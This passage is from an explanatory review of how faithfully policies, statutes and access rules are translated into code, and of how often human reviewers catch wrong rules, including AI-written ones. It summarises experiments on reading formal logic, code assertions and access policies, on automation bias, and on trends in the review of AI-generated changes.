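A few participants sensed that something was wrong. Two programmers thought the fraud loophole seemed wrong but went with what they took the text to mean. On another team, a law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline they were working from, and they changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

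The same passage uses the phrase "undue hardship", which has no agreed meaning. Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship, but US courts use two competing standards to judge this. All the law students recognised the phrase as ambiguous, but none of the nine teams made up only of computer scientists did, and six of those teams just asked users whether it applied. One of the six mixed teams sent users to a lawyer, and the other five replaced the phrase with stricter conditions that seemed easier to code. Several defined a "minimal" standard of living as the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it.

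The participants were students working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects. The study also didn't involve AI-written code. Still, it gives reason to doubt that adding a subject expert to a review is enough if the expert never sees how the code handles particular cases.

### Settle the question first, or leave it open?

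Nobody with authority over bankruptcy law approved the poverty line as a test of hardship. Whether that alone makes the test an error depends on which of two views of rules one accepts.

One view is that the rule-maker should remove ambiguity before anyone translates the rule, and that any choice the rule-maker didn't approve is drift, even a sensible one. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) supports the first claim, arguing from a road transport regulation that laws enforced by automatic procedures should be logically perfect and unambiguous. The argument for the second claim is mostly about who has the authority to interpret the rule. As Merigoux (2022) points out in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, an unelected programmer otherwise has to capture both the letter and the intent of the law. Settling questions early also gives reviewers something definite to check against.

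An article in Communications of the ACM notes that US income tax law doesn't mention rounding to whole cents, so someone has to choose a method. In the article, the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky explains that the government makes nearly all of the judgment calls when it designs the tax forms, which software companies then code. Those choices can still be contested, but the government has the authority to make them.

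The weakness of this view is that rule-makers can't foresee every question. The people who wrote speed limits had no reason to think about sensors that take a reading every second.

The opposing view is that rules need discretion, and that any code loses some of it. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s over a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but much less clearly covers a military truck mounted as a war memorial. A person can consider what the ban is for, while whoever writes the code must define "vehicle" in advance. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers often assume some leniency, so perfect enforcement can do harm they never intended. It proposes that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgment at another. If cameras detect the offence, for example, a person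 might decide whether to issue the ticket.

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that ordinary people may blame someone who follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

But discretion also leaves room for bias and corruption. A reviewer who accepts every difference as interpretation will catch no errors.

The two views can be combined. In the copyright study, participants put an asterisk on vague terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" to show that a person had to interpret them. An access rule can similarly send unclear requests to a manager. The translator shouldn't settle such questions silently, as the first view holds, but the owner may prefer to leave them to a person, as the second holds.

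### Asking the owner about a case

It can be impossible to get an authoritative answer in advance about which reading of a statute is correct. Witt and colleagues explain that Australian courts rule only on actual disputes, so they can't settle the question for someone encoding the statute. A company encoding its own policy has an easier task, because it can usually ask the head of customer service what the policy means.

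This allows a practical test: a difference counts as drift if the policy's owner, shown a concrete case, rejects the outcome. The owner is the person or body with authority over the policy. They don't need to read code, but they do need a distinguishing example. (Some tools can find and present such cases.)

In the bank example, the code counts refused transfers towards a $50,000 limit. Suppose a customer tries to send $40,000 but mistypes the account number, so the bank refuses the transfer. When the customer corrects the number and tries again, the code blocks the payment because the two attempts add up to $80,000. The policy's owner may never have thought about the difference between attempts and outcomes, but can probably say whether this payment should go through.

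| Owner's answer | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The code's outcome is right | No drift in this case | Keep the case as a test |
| The code's outcome is wrong | Drift | Correct the code, and the policy if its wording was the cause |
| Either outcome is acceptable | A permitted interpretation | Record the choice |
| A person should decide each time | Drift, whichever outcome the code gives | Send such cases to a person |

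Under this test, a choice that nobody approved in advance is not drift if the owner accepts it afterwards. The test can also find drift in code that is faithful to the policy's wording. For example, a program that issues 600 tickets for ten minutes of speeding may match the law's wording, but it is drift if a police chief rejects that outcome. The remedy is then to clarify the rule as well as the code.

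Each answer shows only whether one request belongs to *I*, the set that the author means to permit. A single rejection proves that *T*, the set that the code permits, differs from *I*. Approvals can't prove that the two sets are equal unless they cover every kind of case. The bankruptcy tools would have passed this check for many debtors with a single debt, then failed it for the first debtor with two debts.

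### When the owner wavers

If a policy's owner gives different answers to the same case on different days, the policy has no settled meaning for that case, and it would be unfair to call either translation wrong. The reviewer has found a gap in the policy, and the owner needs to make a ruling and write it down. The same applies to a committee whose members disagree, but the committee also needs a procedure for deciding whose answer counts.

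Sometimes two similar cases get inconsistent answers. Suppose the shop's head of service approves a refund 33 days after delivery for one customer and refuses it for another. It helps to ask how the two cases differ. If the first customer was in hospital, the head of service may have had an unwritten exception in mind. If the head of service can't name a relevant difference, one of the answers was probably a mistake.

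The test has more trouble with owners who change their minds. Suppose the code refuses a refund for a final-sale item that arrived broken, and the policy's owner, the head of service, sees the case and says the customer should get the money back. If the owner only ever meant the ban for customers who regret a purchase, the difference is drift. But the owner may have meant the ban to cover broken items too and now regret it. In that case the code was right until the policy changed, and the test as stated would wrongly count the difference as a translation error.

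It therefore makes sense to ask the policy's owner both what should happen in this case and what they meant when they wrote the policy. The second answer may be unreliable, because people can't always separate what they meant from what they now wish they had meant. This hardly matters for repairs, since the policy and the code both need to change either way, but it matters a great deal for judging a translator or a reviewer. For that purpose, the safest approach is to collect the owner's answers to a set of cases before anyone translates the policy. Those cases may miss the places where the translation goes wrong, so the owner will have to judge some later. The reviewer can describe the facts of these later cases without revealing what the code did, so that the owner isn't just reacting to it.

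How someone describes a case can also affect the answer. The programmers in the speeding experiment refused to live under their own programs, but they were judging as drivers and might have answered differently as police officers. A refund case described only from the customer's side can have the same problem.

Researchers need to treat cases without a stable answer separately when they measure how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose the owner would reject 8 of 100 translations and has no settled view on choices in another 12. A reviewer marks only the 8 the owner would reject as wrong. The detection rate is 40% if the researchers count all 20 as errors, but 100% if they count only the 8.

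## How often do people catch a wrong rule by reading it?

People who check formal rules by reading them seem to miss about half of the wrong ones. The evidence comes mostly from experiments where researchers had set the right answers beforehand, so participants didn't have to ask a policy owner what a rule was for. None of the participants was reviewing an AI's translation of their own organisation's policy, so the figures show how hard the task is but can't predict how many wrong rules reviewers in a particular workplace would catch.

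### Rules for a robot

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a simulated robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding its opponents. Each rule limits the routes the robot may take, and participants had to decide whether every route the rule allowed would win. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times.

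A wrong rule can be hard to catch by reading because it can be too permissive even when each of its conditions looks sensible. Suppose a robot starts at home, and a rule meant to describe winning requires it to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, be at home at some point in the first 30, and stay clear of the opponent for the first 20. The robot meets the second condition before it moves, so it never has to bring the flag back. It could also run into the opponent at step 25 and still satisfy the rule.

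Some participants were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups that work with formal logic. Each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, deciding whether the rule was valid, invalid because no route could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed a loss. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorers earned a bonus.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With three possible answers, random guessing would have scored about 33%. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so a participant who approved every rule would have scored above average.

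| Way of answering | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Choose one of the three answers at random | 33% |
| Participants' actual average | 45% |
| Answer "valid" every time | 50% |

Accuracy on the faulty rules matters most to someone relying on a review. Most of participants' answers about valid rules were right, but most of their answers about rules that allowed a loss were wrong. Random guessing would also get most of the faulty rules wrong, but it would do just as badly on the valid ones, so the gap suggests a bias towards approval. Siu and colleagues think participants may have looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. Testing the shop's refund code with only an ordinary small refund would be misleading in the same way.

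Participants may have caught somewhat more of the faulty rules than their accuracy on those rules suggests, because those who rejected a rule for the wrong reason got no credit. In a workplace, that rejection would still have sent the rule back for correction.

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28).

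Siu and colleagues also tested whether the notation was the problem by showing some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols probably weren't the main obstacle. Even in plain English, participants had to work out everything that a set of conditions allows.

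### Making people show their work

Making reviewers try out some routes before they answer might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people and a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. Two groups had to draw routes that obeyed the rule before answering: three winning routes to call the rule valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each route obeyed the rule. A third group answered without having to draw routes.

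| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes took about twice as long, and the gains in accuracy were not statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight people who had given up, which may have raised the averages.

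Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Most of the apparent improvement on the earlier 45% could come from having fewer answers to choose from. A rough correction for guessing is

corrected score = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate).

This gives about 18% for the first experiment and 30% for the second. The correction assumes that people who didn't know the answer guessed at random, which is doubtful if they were inclined to approve. The second experiment's rules were also longer, so the two scores are still hard to compare.

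Drawing routes didn't help much, perhaps partly because people often drew them wrong. In the group without software checks, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But drawing correct routes wasn't enough either. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had found three winning routes that the rule allowed, but it could still allow a losing one.

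One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checked whether the rule would stop it. A policy reviewer could imagine an employee trying to get an improper refund. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and others who look for loopholes might be better at this task than experts in logic, but they didn't test that.

Unlike the earlier work, the follow-up found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the bias towards approval is less certain than the low accuracy. However, when Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from a separate study of temporal logic, they again found that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

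### What trained readers get wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began that separate study after two of them attended a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, a related notation. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed. The study tested students who had learned the logic in class and 29 researchers who had used it before.

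The students made mistakes in 23% to 24% of their translations from short formulas into English, and the researchers in 15%. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers. This is mildly encouraging for review, which is closer to reading formulas than to writing them. But the formulas were very short, and most described a panel with three lights. A reviewer must also compare a formula's meaning with what somebody intended, which the task didn't require.

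Many of the mistakes were about time. In this logic, a formula that keeps an account "suspended until reviewed" also requires the review to happen eventually, but half of one class and nine of 11 students in a later one missed that kind of requirement. Some people also thought that the suspension had to end when the review took place, which the formula doesn't require. Readers also tended to supply a missing "always". Without "always" in front, the formula "if a login fails, lock the account" applies only at the first moment, so a reader who mentally adds the word will approve a rule that ignores every later failure.

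Most of these misreadings matter more for rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as those in Dogwood, than for ordinary Cedar or Rego rules, which usually apply to one request at a time.

According to Siu and colleagues' summary of older research on Z, another specification language, computer scientists trained in Z didn't always reason from the formula. When it referred to something familiar from the real world, they relied on what they knew about that thing instead. This problem could affect any policy. A reviewer of the shop's refund code, for example, could accept "days since order" for the same reason.

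### Programmers and access rules

Experiments with ordinary programming languages give similar results, so unfamiliar logic can't be the whole explanation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw a short function, a description of what it should do, and an assertion (a line of code that checks the function's result), and had to decide whether the assertion was correct.

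The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment. More experienced programmers did no better, nor did people who saw a plain-language comment explaining the assertion.

An assertion counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one result that it should have accepted, so the 49% is how often people caught rules that were too restrictive. People also struggled in the robot experiment, where the rules that allowed a loss were too permissive.

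The average also hides large differences between individual errors. Kaufman and Murali give separate results for several functions, and four of them appear below.

| Function | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| common (elements shared by two lists) | 10% | 8% |
| has_close_elements (whether any two numbers are close together) | 18% | 23% |
| any_int (a check that includes whether all inputs are whole numbers) | 75% | 18% |
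| match_parens (a check on brackets) | 82% | 82% |

Each percentage is based on only about 14 answers, but most people accepted both versions of the first assertion and rejected both versions of the last. The high detection rate for match_parens therefore doesn't mean that people understood the error. They could reliably tell the correct version from the incorrect one only for any_int.

A second study, in which ten developers described their reasoning aloud, suggests why any_int was easier. Participants could compare its assertion with the description one condition at a time, and they noticed that the requirement for whole numbers was missing. The error in the "common" assertion appeared only when someone worked through the right kind of example, such as a first list that contained the number 1 twice. The assertion then required two copies in the result, although the description called for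 one. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who compares a policy with its code sentence by sentence may find a missing final-sale rule but overlook a misplaced "or".

Programmers also spent longer on the incorrect assertions they caught (123 seconds on average) than on those they accepted (97 seconds). Lahiri cites a similarly low success rate from a small study, in which developers without a special tool correctly judged AI-written code 40% of the time.

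*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tested a task closer to policy review, in which 41 graduate students and software engineers read access policies for Amazon's cloud storage. One policy contained several narrow permissions and a broad one that opened every storage folder. When participants read the raw code, 61% correctly listed everything the policy exposed, and the other 39% gave a wrong or incomplete answer.

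The participants also compared two policies that looked different but had the same effect. Only 44% correctly said that the second policy granted no new access, and only 39% said that it removed none. The questions asked people to list what had changed, which may have led them to expect a change. AI translations will often differ harmlessly from the wording a reviewer expects, so false alarms like these could take up much of the reviewer's time.

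### Errors that experts leave behind

Specialists who take their time also miss errors. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, used software to recheck specifications that other researchers had reviewed by hand and labelled wrong, weak or strong. For 64 of them, the software took examples with known answers, changed the answers, and checked whether the specification rejected the changed answers. At least three specifications labelled strong accepted wrong answers.

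One of these was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists, but didn't require the result to include every shared element. If the lists shared 4 and 5, an answer containing only 4 would pass. The same mistake in a hospital policy would turn "all nurses on the ward, and nobody else, may open the record" into "nobody except nurses on the ward may open the record", which could leave some nurses without access.

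The three errors in 64 specifications don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers caught or how many the software missed. Some of the test cases were also wrong. For example, the researchers had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed its test.

Stronger and more recent evidence comes from mathematics. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They reviewed every translation in depth, looking for missing conditions, wrong edge cases and misreadings of the paper. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the translations, and the audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%).

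In another seven cases, the audits showed that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Policies can go wrong in the same two ways, since the code can differ from the text, as in the 11 mistakes, or the text can differ from what its authors meant, as in these seven cases. When the mathematicians couldn't tell what a paper meant, they asked its authors, as a policy reviewer might ask the policy's owner.

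The 22% excludes any mistakes the human review had already caught, so it is not a miss rate either. The theorems were much harder than most company policies, but the reviewers were experts in both the subject and the language, a combination few companies could match.

Faulty mathematical statements often come to light when someone tries to prove them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that was mistranslated into a weaker version than he intended, and reports that nobody had noticed until an AI solved it with a trivial proof. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports 16 translated problems that had no solution as written because of slips such as missing brackets. A wrong access rule gives no such warning, because the engine keeps permitting and denying requests.

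### What code reviewers find when asked

The errors people find also depend on what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a 160-line code change containing two planted security flaws. One wrote a user's password to an error log, and the other used MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break, to protect passwords.

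One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security problems. A third also got a 22-question security checklist, and a fourth got a seven-question checklist tailored to the code. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the planted flaws.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
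| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems raised the odds of finding a flaw about eightfold, and the checklists added no significant further benefit. Some people given no special instructions said they had focused on things like structure and readability. The only one of them who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about that problem.

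These detection rates don't carry over directly to translated policies. Reviewers need to know that the outdated method is unsafe to catch it, whereas they can check a translated rule against the written policy. The effect of the instruction seems more likely to carry over. Someone asked only to "review" a generated policy may check whether the code is tidy, so it makes sense to ask explicitly whether it permits or forbids anything that the written policy doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested how much that would help.

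Braz and colleagues also summarise earlier research on checklists, which found mixed results. In one experiment, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems in code and raised half as many false alarms. Two studies of requirements documents, which resemble written policies more closely than code does, found no significant difference in the number of defects people detected. A checklist probably helps only if its questions make people do something they wouldn't otherwise do, such as finding the code for every sentence of the policy.

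There is less evidence on the effects of a rule's length and a reviewer's expertise. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length, but their longest rule had only 49 symbols. Braz and colleagues gave everyone the same change, so length didn't vary. Expertise helped a little in some experiments and not at all in others. The experiments mostly measured skill in logic or programming, and nobody tested whether knowing the policy's subject helps a reviewer spot mistakes.

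### An illustration with 31 faulty rules

As an illustration, suppose a reviewer who catches 45% of faulty rules had to find the 31 among NGAC-IR's 714. The 45% was overall accuracy in the robot experiment, but it is close to the 49% detection rate that Kaufman and Murali measured.

The reviewer would catch about 14 of the faulty rules and miss 17. Correcting the rules caught would lower the error rate from 4.3% to 2.4%. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, the share of 20-rule policies with no errors would rise from 42% to about 62%. Review would therefore be worth doing, but more than a third of these policies would still contain an error.

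A reviewer would also raise many false alarms. At the rates Kaufman and Murali measured, the reviewer would catch 15 of the 31 faulty rules but also reject 178 of the 683 correct ones, so only about one in 13 rejected rules would be faulty. Whoever handled the rejections would spend most of their time on correct rules and might start to dismiss the reviewer's objections.

A second reviewer would help less than simple arithmetic suggests, because some errors are hard for almost everyone to notice. If two people each had an independent 45% chance of catching each error, together they would catch about 70%, or 22 of the 31. But if only 10% of reviewers notice a particular error, two people working separately have a 19% chance of catching it.

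Real reviewers who wrote the policy themselves might do better than these figures. Most participants in the experiments were judging somebody else's rules, while a policy's author may immediately recognise an outcome as wrong. But the author has to see the outcome first, and many policy authors can't read code. Higher stakes might also make real reviewers more careful than the participants, who risked little more than a few dollars or a gift card.

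Other differences would probably make real reviews less reliable. In the robot and assertion experiments, about half the items were wrong, so participants had good reason to keep looking. In the NGAC-IR example, a reviewer would approve an average of 22 correct rules for each faulty one. The experiments were also short. Kaufman and Murali limited each person to ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that many. Participants spent an average of 134 seconds on each assertion, and at that pace, reviewing 714 rules would take more than 26 hours.

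## Do people check less carefully when a machine wrote it?

Programmers don't seem to check code less carefully when told that an AI wrote it, and some spend longer on it. But AI can weaken a review in other ways. Reviewers who receive a list of problems from an AI mostly look at the parts of the code it mentions, and AI produces more code than people have time to read closely. The evidence comes from programmers, many of whom use AI every day, reviewing ordinary code. A compliance officer approving an access rule may be more trusting.

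Research on automation bias began with studies of pilots and others who supervise automatic systems. In a 2010 review of that research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey describe two kinds of error: errors of commission, when people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer of the shop's refund code would make an error of commission by approving "days since order" because the AI wrote it, and an error of omission by overlooking the missing final-sale rule because the AI didn't flag it.

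### Other explanations for a missed error

A reviewer may approve a wrong rule for reasons other than deference to the machine. The rule may be hard to understand, whoever wrote it. Even researchers who knew temporal logic mistranslated 15% of very short formulas in Greenman and colleagues' study, which involved no AI. The reviewer may also have too many rules to read, or nobody to ask. If a colleague wrote "days since order", the reviewer could ask whether they had a reason for it, but an AI translation may have no author who can explain it.

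To separate these explanations, researchers could show people identical rules, some correct and some wrong, and vary who had supposedly written them.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers approve more wrong rules when they think an AI wrote them |
| Difficult rules | Reviewers miss more errors in complicated rules, whoever the stated author is |
| Too many rules | Reviewers miss more errors as the number of rules grows, whoever the stated author is |
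| Nobody to ask | Reviewers miss fewer errors when they can question someone who knows what each rule is for |

The researchers would need to measure false alarms as well as the detection rate. A reviewer who distrusts AI might reject more of everything, which would raise the detection rate even if they understood the rules no better.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on translated policies, but several groups have tried parts of it on code.

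### The same code with different labels

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues came closest to testing this in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). They asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes, some correct and some incorrect, and varied the code's complexity and whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the label had no statistically supported effect, but people accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. This suggests that difficulty mattered more than automation bias, although the label could have had an effect too small to detect.

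*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to test whether an AI label changes how people read code. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some pieces as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each piece carried the label for some participants and not for others.

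Participants looked at the labelled code for longer. The label made little difference on very short pieces, but it added about 5 seconds on a six-line piece that took about 15 seconds to read, and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line piece. But participants' eyes moved across labelled and unlabelled code in steps of about the same length. Longer steps suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that participants were no more thorough with labelled code, although many said they had been more thorough.

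Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the researchers highlighted the code. Some participants looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether they matched. A policy reviewer has to make a similar comparison, with the written policy in place of the prompt. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

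In interviews afterwards, 20 participants said they had applied the same standards to all the code. The other 12 had looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI less concentrated on whether the logic was correct, while those who trusted it more expected fewer logical errors and paid more attention to readability and style. Focusing on readability and style would be risky when checking a translated policy, because tidy code can still leave out the final-sale rule.

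Knowing that a person wrote the code can also make reviewers less careful. One game developer told the researchers that strangely complex code probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but would immediately look suspicious if it came from an AI.

In a larger experiment, labelling code as written with AI had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. A message with each piece said whether its author had used AI, and a job title marked the author as junior or senior. Engineers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior engineer had written it.

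Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues report ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs the engineers found. At first, some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. They also didn't check how many participants had noticed the AI label. The seniority result may still be a warning for policy review, because reviewers might treat an AI translation more gently if it comes from the head of security than if it comes from a new employee.

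Two smaller studies suggest that an AI label makes people more cautious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants worked on machine-generated code. Those who knew where the code came from searched and verified more, and repaired it better. In an older experiment, which Rahman and colleagues also summarise, 37 students were slightly less willing to accept changes labelled as a machine's work. That study used an automated repair tool from before the era of language models.

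None of these experiments found that people approved wrong code more often because they thought an AI had written it. But reactions seem to depend on experience with AI. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that difference came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. People who own policies but don't write code could also react differently, but these experiments didn't include them.

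### When an AI says where to look

Automation bias is easier to see when an AI supplies part of the review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, to review small programs in Java or Python. The programs contained 48 planted problems, from duplicated code to logical errors. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a GPT-4 review, whose comments they could keep, change or delete.

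| | Started from scratch | Started from GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Median share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers combined | 484 | 371 |

Developers with GPT-4's review reported more problems, but they found no more of the planted ones. They kept an average of 89% of the AI's points. The problems GPT-4 added were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the problems from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious), and the additional ones from GPT-4 averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. GPT-4 also missed a serious error in a program that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but did the calculation in base 8.

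GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had then found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50%, so they added little to what the AI had found. The 71% estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the remaining problems were no harder to find, and GPT-4 had probably picked out some of the easy ones. But the developers also concentrated their comments on the places GPT-4 had named, while different people who started from scratch looked at a wider range of lines.

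This pattern fits an error of omission, in which people overlook what the machine's output leaves out. The experiment is less informative about errors of commission, because it doesn't show how many of the points developers kept were wrong.

The developers reviewed some programs with a third starting point, a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written it and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but told participants that it was automatic. The developers' final reviews usually still named every planted problem, so they could benefit from good advice. Neither the ordinary AI review nor this ideal one saved them time or made them more confident.

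GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably miss fewer serious problems. Reviewers might then do better overall but still overlook whatever the AI missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own, which would keep it from influencing their first reading.

Code translated from a policy could steer a checker's attention in a similar way, even without an AI-written review, because someone who reads the code first may never think about the missing final-sale rule. This is an inference, since Tufano and colleagues used AI to write the reviews, not the code.

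### More code to review

The amount of code also affects how closely people can read it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 public AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, which others can review before adding them to a project. The researchers compared early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026 and looked for traces left by AI tools in the changes.

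People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. However, the gap disappeared when projects were weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes. The gap probably came from projects that produced many AI changes and reviewed relatively few of them, so it isn't good evidence that a typical reviewer neglects AI code.

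By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen much further, to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI changes and 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Their monthly totals can also be used to calculate comments per change. All the figures in the table cover only changes that a person reviewed and exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk.

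| | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI | June 2026, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines per change | 366 | 772 | 603 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Comments per change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change than in early 2024, and about the same number whether or not the change showed traces of AI. Comments per line fell mostly because the changes were larger. This fits the explanation that reviewers have too much code to read better than the explanation that they relax when they see AI code. Larger changes are still a concern, because a wrong condition is easier to overlook among 772 lines than among 366.

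These figures measure reviewers' attention only roughly. The line counts include files that software generates, which people rarely need to read, and a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about good code. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some of the "other" changes contain AI code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Accounts that submit changes in bulk had much lower review rates. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that added at least 300 changes to projects in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only about 20% in June 2026. The drop was smaller in projects that stayed active throughout, where the quarterly median was 40%. The researchers chose the accounts by volume alone and didn't check how much AI they used.

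Human review became more common in a different set of GitHub projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at accepted changes that AI agents had written. In mid-2025, more than half of these changes had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. Agarwal and colleagues note that another study found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more agent changes and commented less over time.

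Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' changes in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. AI changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Policy translation raises the same question. A policy's author who asks an AI to translate it and then approves the translation knows what the policy was meant to do, but nobody else has checked the result.

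Agarwal and colleagues couldn't explain these trends from the data, so they sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. They used a language model to label passages, then built a theory of how AI affects review, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. They argue that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. Such writing overrepresents enthusiasts and companies with something to sell, and some of it may be AI-generated, so the theory still needs testing.

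### What reviewers say they do

Many programmers say they review AI-written code more strictly. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. When still unsure about a change, 43.9% would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a human had.

For AI changes, more of them also counted their own reasoning about critical cases as sufficient evidence (55.2%, compared with 28.5% for human changes), and they relied less on how much of the code the tests covered. That would be a good habit for policy review, where an AI may have written the tests from the same misreading as the code. But these answers are self-reported, and in the eye-tracking experiment, people who said they read AI code more thoroughly spent more time on it without scanning it any more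 closely.

Another survey, reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), suggests that many programmers don't read AI code closely in everyday work. Only 25% of respondents thoroughly read every line before running it, and 99.1% had at some point accepted AI code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often (a correlation of 0.66). Careless reading could let more bugs through, but people who use AI more would also have more chances to accept code this way and to encounter bugs. About half of respondents with at least eight years' experience read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less.

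These respondents were mostly describing code they had requested themselves, and they could skip reading it. Participants in a review experiment had little else to do, so the experiments may miss much of the carelessness that comes with routine use.

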